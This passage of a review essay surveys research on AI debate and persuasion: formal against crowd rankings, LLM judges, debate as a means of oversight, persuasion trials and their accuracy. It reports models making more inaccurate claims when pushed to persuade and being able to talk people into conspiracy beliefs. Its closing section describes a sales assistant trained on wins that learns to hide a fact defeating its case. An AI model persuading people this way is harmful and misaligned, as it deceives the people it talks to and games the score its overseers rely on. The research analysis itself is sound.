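| Set-up | Rank with the crowd | Rank by formal wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, base | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
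| GPT-4o, retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, base | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3, retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, base | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, retrieval | 6 | 5 |

For each of the three models, the retrieval version ranked higher than the base version with the crowd but lower by formal wins. The multi-agent additions alone had less consistent effects. They lowered GPT-4o's rank with the crowd and raised Grok 3 from twelfth to third by formal wins.

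Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between fluent rhetoric and formal strength of argument. Most of the students still didn't out-argue the models. Students also filled the bottom eight formal places, and their average formal rank was 14, compared with 8 for the models. A randomly chosen model would have a higher formal rank than a randomly chosen student 77% of the time.

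The gap is clearer within each group. Among the students, the two rankings put half of all pairs (39 of 78) in opposite orders, as unrelated rankings would on average, so the crowd's opinion of a student did not predict how that student did under the rules. The student the crowd liked best came twentieth by formal wins, and the student it ranked last came tenth. Among the models, the rankings put 22 of 36 pairs in opposite orders.

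Some of this may be noise. Only 48 debates involved a student, so each student had fewer than five results on average. A ranking based on so few results would match poorly even with a closely related measure. The base version of Mistral Medium never debated a person, so its second place is based on its results against other models. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the study exploratory.

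### When a model decides that it has lost

In the grounded game, an opponent who has run out of legal questions has to concede. On PERSUASIO, no debater has to concede, so one who never does can't do worse than draw. A language-model debater also determines whether its own last reply conceded the debate. The formal ranking therefore depends partly on how readily each debater concedes, which Robinson and colleagues acknowledge may differ between models.

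Other studies suggest that models give in easily. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment on controversial topics with 266 participants, some of whom debated a chatbot. Their opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's stated position moved steadily towards theirs. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) found that models, including GPT-4o, gave way even to misleading persuasion. A model's concession is therefore weak evidence that its opponent had the better argument. PERSUASIO's instructions may have partly offset this tendency, since they rank conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

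The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o labelled the moves in debates with students, and on a test of 60 sentences it scored about 0.6 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The main problem was confusing *why* with other questions, which can't end a debate. But the score stayed below 0.8 even after the researchers removed either category, so GPT-4o may have missed some concessions or labelled other moves as concessions.

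Robinson and colleagues suggest that models lack the foresight to plan an argument, and that training on human approval has taught them to sound polished instead. Readier concessions would produce the same pattern. The researchers propose trying a neutral judge, which could help tell these explanations apart if it assessed all 192 transcripts. The results would still cover only one topic. Some of the students who debated it weren't sure what the left and the right stand for, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and have since been overtaken by newer ones.

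The crowd's ranking is more reliable, because every pair of debaters received 42 judgements. People often disagreed about a given pair of excerpts, but rankings based only on the judgements of women, of men, or of people with one political leaning were much the same. The 447 right-leaning judges produced a ranking somewhat closer to the formal one, though this could easily be chance in a group of that size.

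The models look less dominant against stronger human opponents. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, matched Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, and independent raters judged the model the winner in 51.2% of them. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality. The clean sweep on PERSUASIO was probably partly due to the students' inexperience.

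The crowd's ranking also doesn't measure whether people changed their minds, since someone firmly opposed to a side could still say which of its two speakers did the better job.

### Debating well and labelling badly

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether a model that argues convincingly also understands the structure of the argument. They collected 51 debates, of which 38 were between a person and a model. In 28 of those, GPT-4 Turbo followed a dialogue game for teaching debate that descends from Mackenzie's 1979 system. Under the original rules the model sometimes questioned every statement its opponent made, so de Wynter and Yuan limited its questions and added rules for conceding.

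People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates, but only 11% of participants, or about three people, said they had changed their position. The low number isn't surprising, because participants were asked to pick topics, preferably ones they had strong views on. De Wynter and Yuan link the concessions to people dropping out, which suggests that some conceded to leave the debate.

Another 15 people listened to recordings of the debates, made with artificial voices so that typing skill wouldn't matter. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved reported a change of position 62% of the time. The figure was about 34% both for those who knew which speakers were AI and for those who knew only that at least one was. With five people in each group, a couple of impressionable listeners could account for much of that difference. The two groups that knew about the AI reported a change in a third of their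 answers, but their ratings of agreement before and after showed none. Research on the death penalty had found a similar mismatch between the changes people report and the changes found by repeated measurement.

De Wynter and Yuan then had five professional annotators and four other models label the transcripts for whether a speaker gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, how strong each argument was, and who won. The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments (a weighted kappa of 0.86), but much less about the winner (0.41). The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6. In debates between a person and a model, the labeling models chose the model as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. The labeling models also often chose a winner whose arguments they had scored lower than the loser's.

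The paper concludes that a model can sustain a convincing debate without understanding what it is about. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the models that did the labelling, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, were unreliable judges. A developer who used one of them to score a persuasion system would have overrated the system. The labelling models were deliberately not the ones that had debated, so their mistakes don't show that the debaters lacked understanding. A person can also argue well and be poor at classifying premises.

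### Two winners in San Francisco

IBM's Project Debater was an earlier kind of system, which built its speeches from a collection of about 10 billion sentences. In February 2019 it argued for subsidising preschools in front of a live audience, against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world debating championship. Audience votes before and after the debate decided the winner, and Synced (2019) reports that support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%. But almost 60% of the audience said the machine had enriched their knowledge, compared with 20% for Natarajan. Fortune (2019) describes the same split.

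VentureBeat (2019) called the vote a draw, saying that 17% had changed their minds on each side. It appears to have misread a single 17-point shift, since other outlets agree that Natarajan won. According to Government Technology, 416 people voted both times.

The two results are compatible, because someone can learn a lot about the benefits of preschool from one speaker and then hear from the other that the money would do more good elsewhere. The voting rule also gave Natarajan more room to gain. Only 13% of the audience opposed subsidies at the start, so the machine had few opponents to convert, and Natarajan won even though at least 70% of the audience still didn't share his position. Without a second audience that heard no debate, or heard a weaker debater in his place, one can't tell how much of the shift was due to his skill.

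Noam Slonim of IBM told Scientific American, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that the system did better on the knowledge question in almost all its debates with people. It also did better on that question in its 2018 debate about space exploration with the Israeli champion Noa Ovadia, which IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* recounts. If the organisers in San Francisco had asked only that question, they would have declared the machine the winner.

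That contest does not show how persuasive current systems are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that recent models changed people's attitudes more than elite debaters did.

### From ratings to beliefs

People who design health campaigns often test a message by asking readers how persuasive they find it. Researchers call these ratings *perceived* effectiveness and distinguish them from *actual* effectiveness, which is the message's effect on what readers think or do. The two correlate, and designers have treated this as a reason to choose the message with the higher ratings. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that the correlation can't justify the choice.

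For example, suppose three householders read leaflet X about heat pumps and three others read leaflet Y. Each rates their leaflet's persuasiveness from 1 to 7, and a researcher measures how much their belief in the pump rises on a 100-point scale.

| Leaflet | Ratings | Rise in belief | Average rating | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 5, 7 | 0, 4, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 5, 9 | 4 | 5 |

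Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and rise is 0.9, yet the leaflet with the better ratings changed beliefs less. Most of the correlation comes from differences between readers, because those who were more impressed by their leaflet also changed their beliefs more. A designer choosing between leaflets needs to know the difference in average rise, which the correlation doesn't show.

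There is some evidence in favour of ratings. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two datasets, each from about 200 people, on messages that try to frighten their readers. A model in which perceived effectiveness leads to actual effectiveness fitted better than the reverse. If that is right, making a message seem more persuasive can help it persuade. But the answers were collected at one point in time, which makes them weak evidence of what causes what, and the problem of choosing between leaflets would remain.

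Belluzzo and colleagues also found a link. Their raters' opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they named as the winner. The better case may have changed their minds, or they may have changed their minds for some other reason and then given the win to the side they now agreed with.

Measured attitude change is a more reliable substitute for behaviour than ratings of persuasiveness are for attitude change. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The differences in effectiveness between messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So a heat-pump company that can't wait for next winter's sales could measure its readers' attitudes to get a good idea of which leaflet would sell more pumps, though not how many pumps either would sell.

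Some developers use no human judges. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge a system, also called ARGUS, that models its audience's beliefs before writing an argument. On one set of debate topics, with GPT-5-mini writing the arguments, ARGUS won 82.5% of its direct comparisons with other methods, while a simpler method that drafts a plan and then writes won 22.5%. But when the same judge scored each text separately for persuasiveness, the simpler method got 4.21 out of 5 and ARGUS got 4.19. Both the size and the direction of the advantage therefore depended on whether the judge compared texts or scored them separately. Hu also tested ARGUS on models playing sceptical readers, but this test has the same weaknesses as any test on simulated listeners.

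### Debates between AI systems before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In the kitchen example, a second salesperson arguing against the pump would have good reason to mention that the test took place in a new, well-insulated house. A persuasive debater is useful here only if the judge reaches the right answer.

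In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and debates written by Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known science and technology, and roughly half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Among those who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

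The gain from debate is statistically significant, but random guessing after the debate would also have raised accuracy, to 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of identical AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

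A debater can also win votes by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about who was guilty in a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. Among 369 human judges, the rewrites moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debater who tried the same tricks might gain less.

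Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order. But the side with the true answer always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

The judges' explanations better indicate when a verdict follows the truth. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits earlier work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can beat a single adviser when the judge lacks decisive evidence and the debaters can bring it out, for example by quoting from a passage the judge can't see. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues report that when debaters have no extra information, debate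 doesn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. A householder judging a debate about heat pumps would therefore gain most if one side could show them the page of the test report that describes the house.

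## Measured changes in belief and behaviour after arguing with AI

Suppose a company that sells heat pumps puts a chatbot on its website and asks visitors to rate the statement "a heat pump would cut my bills" before and after they talk to it. The average rating rises from 40 out of 100 to 52. Part of that rise may have nothing to do with the chatbot's arguments. Some visitors may feel more agreeable after ten minutes of friendly conversation, and others may reconsider a number they picked in haste.

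Researchers can separate these effects by randomly assigning who hears the arguments. If a second group talks to the same model about holidays and goes from 40 to 43, the heat-pump conversation accounts for 9 points of the first group's 12-point rise. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate much more precise because people's opinions differ far more at the start than a conversation changes them.

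Polls before and after a public event lack this comparison. Freeborn and colleagues describe the 2018 US Senate committee hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Beforehand, 42% of Americans polled were unsure whom to believe, and days later 22% were. Belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45% and belief in Kavanaugh from 26% to 33%. The testimony probably caused much of this change, but people had also heard days of commentary.

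### Polite answers and public awards

Even with a good control group, people who have just heard a chatbot argue for heat pumps can guess which answer counts as success, and may give it to be helpful. In one of the trials below, on elections, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A later survey partly checks for this problem, since someone who said 60 out of politeness has less reason to say it again months later.

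People who drop out can also distort the result. If people who dislike the chatbot leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on AI and expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5% of people left before the final rating. In two of the four experiments, the dropout rate was lower with AI than with human persuaders. The researchers recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders.

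On the forum ChangeMyView, people award marks when their views change, outside the artificial setting of a paid survey. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 of the forum's posts and their 293,297 comments. They used language models to label replies for ten strategies and to predict, partway through a discussion, whether the original poster would award a mark.

| Strategy in the reply | Association with an award |
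|---|---|
| conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| deflecting attention | −0.48 |

These are coefficients from a statistical model that also uses the forecasts, so they show the direction and relative size of each association but are not simple odds. The forecasts were poor, scoring slightly worse than a reference forecast even after the researchers rescaled them.

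Conceding points usually weakens a player's position in a dialogue game, but on the forum concessions were associated with success. The strategies were not randomly assigned, however. A commenter may concede more to an author who already sounds open to persuasion, and that openness would then explain both the concession and the award. Logical reasoning was also the most common strategy, so its slightly negative coefficient does not mean that giving reasons makes people less likely to be persuaded.

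The award is also an imperfect record of private belief, because authors may give it for a complete reversal, a small qualification or just a good point. Freeborn and colleagues think it almost certainly misses smaller changes.

### How far people move

In the best-known early trial, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. In a follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the method worked even when people did not know they were talking to a machine.

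The method can also work when the model argues for something false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello's group reporting that language models can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

Opinions about well-known politicians move much less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. A conversation raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In a similar trial about legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the effects exceeded 10 points. Most people had presumably heard far less about that proposal than about Trump.

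*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects with GPT-4. In two experiments, they told it to argue against people's views, first on immigration and then on the role of teachers' political views in schools. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. People also became more willing to support a candidate who shared the model's position, but their respect for political opponents hardly changed.

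Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the second of two experiments, each model argued against the participant's view on either a higher minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

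| Trial | People | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | immigration, schools | 2.5 to 4 points |
| Lin and colleagues, American election | over 2,300 | Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | 707 British issues | 9.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | 6,157 | minimum wage, tuition | 12 to 19 points |

In the last row, Chen and colleagues counted how many people crossed the line between supporting a policy and not supporting it, whereas the other rows give average movement along a scale. Their count includes people who moved only slightly to cross the line, but leaves out people who moved a long way without crossing it. Their effects may therefore look several times larger than the others even if people did not change their minds any more.

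### Comparisons with human persuaders

Chen and colleagues also compared models with real campaign advertising. In their first experiment, a conversation with a model about tuition raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. For the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points. The human video on that topic was blank because of a technical fault, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study for comparison.

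The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the model. So the comparison can help a campaign choose between the two formats, but it doesn't show that the model's arguments were better.

In three experiments on British policies, Hackenburg and colleagues had people and models try to persuade strangers in the same format, a text conversation. The strangers were not told whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

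| Persuader | Effect compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| elite debaters | 8.3 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

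When the researchers instead limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and typing speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The rules also barred the human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so they may have been slower than a professional with a stock of good answers. People who already know and trust a persuader may also respond quite differently from the strangers in this study.

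### Dialogue and personal details

In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o, in which the model could answer objections, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message. They compared a general message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encourages people to find their own reasons for changing. All four had similar effects. Sample size probably doesn't explain this, because the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points, and the advantage in the British study was about 3 points or more.

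In a study of 200 Hebrew speakers, Havin and Kleinman's *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found no difference between chatting with a bot and reading paragraphs it had written. People changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after chatting on Telegram and 18.4% after reading. This experiment was much smaller, with 50 people in each condition. It also lacked a group that heard no arguments, so some of the changes may just be people wavering.

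The results may conflict because dialogue helps mainly when it delivers more information. Havin and Kleinman passed each of the bot's messages through a second model, which summarised it and matched it to the user's style. The longer British conversations gave newer models room for many more facts than a 200-word message could hold. This would also explain why the AI lost its advantage over debaters once it had to write short messages slowly. However, this explanation was formed after the fact, and the studies also differed in their models, topics and languages.

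In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025) found that written messages can persuade without dialogue, including on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

Giving the model personal information has had surprisingly little effect in most of these trials. The 2025 British study gave models a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and also trained models on demographic and political details. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. This is consistent with the menu-based tuition-fee system, where tailoring produced a small gain, if any. But the comparison group in the British study also had conversations, and a model told nothing beforehand can still respond to what people say about themselves, such as when a householder mentions the cold. The 0.43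 points therefore measure only what the extra information added to an ordinary conversation.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) appears to conflict with this. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study of 820 people, GPT-4 with basic demographic information had 81.7% higher odds of changing an opinion than a human persuader. If human persuaders changed 30% of opinions, for example, GPT-4 would change about 44%. But the comparison is between a personalised model and a person, so the difference includes every other advantage the model has as well as any effect of personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), an experiment on donation appeals, adds that inaccurate personalisation might backfire.

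Persuasion also depends on what people think of the speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, an effect that a graph of its arguments would not show.

### Counting claims

In the 2025 British study, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions for how the model should persuade. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the plain instruction. Across the eight strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

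In the experiments with debaters, the persuasive effects of both people and models were related to how many checkable claims they made. Unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and AI at human speed made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between the effects of AI and human persuaders.

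In a dialogue game, ten arguments for the same conclusion achieve no more than one, as long as the one stands. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why people may respond to the number of claims. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the point a listener cares about, or listeners may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. We can't tell from the data which of these explains the effect. Giving weight to each claim could be reasonable if the claims are independent evidence, but if listeners judge a case by its length, a persuader would benefit from padding it.

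Lin and colleagues tested how much facts contribute to persuasion by forbidding models to use them. In Canada, a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 points, compared with a model arguing for Mark Carney. Without facts and evidence, the difference was about 3 points. In Poland, the same restriction made no significant difference to people's stated choice.

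Chen and colleagues reused the instruction from the British study and found no benefit overall.

| Model | Told to use information | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The instruction seems to affect different models differently, and forbidding facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make a model worse in other ways too. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was much more likely to urge people to take a concrete action, such as calling their representative. People's opinions changed more in conversations with more of these calls to action, but not in those with more named sources and numbers. Opinions changed less when the model challenged the person's position, as they had on ChangeMyView.

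These are again associations, and a model may suggest calling a representative only once the person has begun to agree. But the GPT-5 result came from random assignment, so "use more facts" can't be a general rule for persuading people. A model may already use as many facts as is helpful, and telling it to use more may only displace something else that was working.

### More persuasive and less accurate

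If the number of claims matters, a persuader has a reason to make claims it can't support. In the 2025 British study, a language model with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the information instruction, which was the most effective, made the most persuasive models less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

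Training for persuasion reduced accuracy less. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would move a listener, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Larger models tended to be more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of only 1.6 points.

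The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points. Each conversation would contain 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

False claims don't seem to be inherently more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both the British study and the election trials, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

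The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy can be avoided. Training models to imitate successful earlier conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. But it didn't make them noticeably more persuasive, so a developer who cared only about persuasion would have no reason to use it.

Listeners' own judgement provides little protection against inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters, people were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

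In the election trials, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A politically balanced group of 801 Americans generally agreed with the automated accuracy ratings for a sample of 80 statements. However, the ratings didn't measure only factual accuracy. A passage praising Harris's transparency scored 0 out of 100 partly because it was subjective. In the published peer review of the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked whether such praise is a factual claim at all.

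### What remains afterwards

| Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| conspiracy theories | two months | nearly all |
| Harris and Trump | over a month | 26%, not clearly above zero |
| British policies, with GPT-4o | one month | 36% to 42% |
| British policies, with several models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

For the American election trial, Vargiu and Nai give a higher figure of roughly a third. This figure comes from comparing each person's change on the day with the change that remained at the follow-up, which 84% of participants completed. This method can show a lasting effect where there is none. Suppose the conversation did nothing and people's ratings varied randomly around a fixed opinion. Someone whose first rating happened to be too low would tend to give higher ratings both after the conversation and a month later, which would look like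 a lasting change.

Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, which reduces the problem without removing it. If all three ratings have the same variance and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, random variation alone would make it look as if a share *r*/(1 + *r*) of the change had lasted, or 47% when *r* is 0.9. Their simulations supporting the method don't rule this out, because in them the whole difference between the first two ratings is an effect of the conversation.

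The 26% comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups again, which avoids the problem. In one such comparison, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris. There was no corresponding difference for Trump.

The study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

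It is unclear why changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better than changes in political views. A person who learns that a piece of evidence was false may rarely hear it defended again, while people hear new arguments about taxes and immigration every week. The trials also measured different things, so part of the difference may come from the questions used.

It is unclear whether a persuader can make up for fading by talking to the same person again. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to one of four models once a week for four weeks, always about the same subject: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. People's conviction in their initial arguments mostly stayed the same, although many said the conversations had changed their opinion to some extent. Those who trusted language models more reported more change.

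This finding is weaker evidence of resistance to persuasion than it seems. People rated their conviction only after each conversation, so the study can't show how much the first conversation changed it. The study had no control group, and the website invited users to look for mistakes in the model's replies. Someone can also be open to persuasion and still rate their original arguments as strong. A better test would randomly assign people to one conversation or several, then compare their beliefs months later.

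### From belief to action

People often fail to do what they intend. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36, so measuring intentions alone would have exaggerated the effect on behaviour.

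Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders don't quite follow that pattern. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang. AI was worse than people at changing intentions, but the two did not differ in their effects on attitudes or behaviour. The meta-analysis dates from 2023, so it mostly covers systems much weaker than today's.

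The election trials measured behaviour by asking people what they would do. Talking with a model that supported their preferred candidate raised Americans' stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points out of 100, compared with talking with a model that supported the opposing candidate. Most had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase. A referee noted that the researchers had not measured actual turnout or donations.

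Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recorded real actions by 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each person to sign one of eight genuine petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something else. It also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence per person.

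The strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| all strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| making a specific plan to act | 21.2 |
| starting with small commitments | 20.6 |
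| information about the issue | 16.2 |

Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, effects on attitudes and on signing were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. But with only 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The correlation also compares combinations rather than people, so it doesn't show that the people who signed had kept the same attitudes.

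In a further analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. The model may have persuaded the first group and prompted the second to act. For example, a householder who already believes a heat pump would cut their bills doesn't need the cold-weather test to persuade them, but a suggestion to ring an installer on Saturday might help them act.

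The study of expert persuaders also measured donations. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation would achieve. That kind of information may work better than general facts about an issue because it gives people a reason to act.

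When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The charity already had the first donation, so a persuader who needs someone to act only once may not care whether the effect lasts. Signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is also easy to do on the spot, but a householder who agrees to buy a heat pump still has to find an installer and several thousand pounds, and can change their mind before the work begins.

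## What an arguing system should be built and tested to do

A company that puts a sales assistant on its website has to decide how to score it. Developers train the model to score well, then use a score again, often the same one, to decide whether the assistant is good enough to release. The score could be based on formal wins, ratings, changes of belief or sales. Each would produce a different assistant and leave some harm unmeasured.

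### Wins and ratings

Formal wins are the easiest target to measure, since a program can detect them from the transcript. An assistant trained to win would learn not to mention D (the test used a new, well-insulated house), because D defeats its case and the householder doesn't know about D. It would also learn whatever makes its practice opponent concede. If that opponent is a language model that gives in easily, repeating the claim may be enough. The tester would see a high win rate but couldn't tell which householders had said "you're right" just to end the conversation, or had never mentioned that they were moving out.

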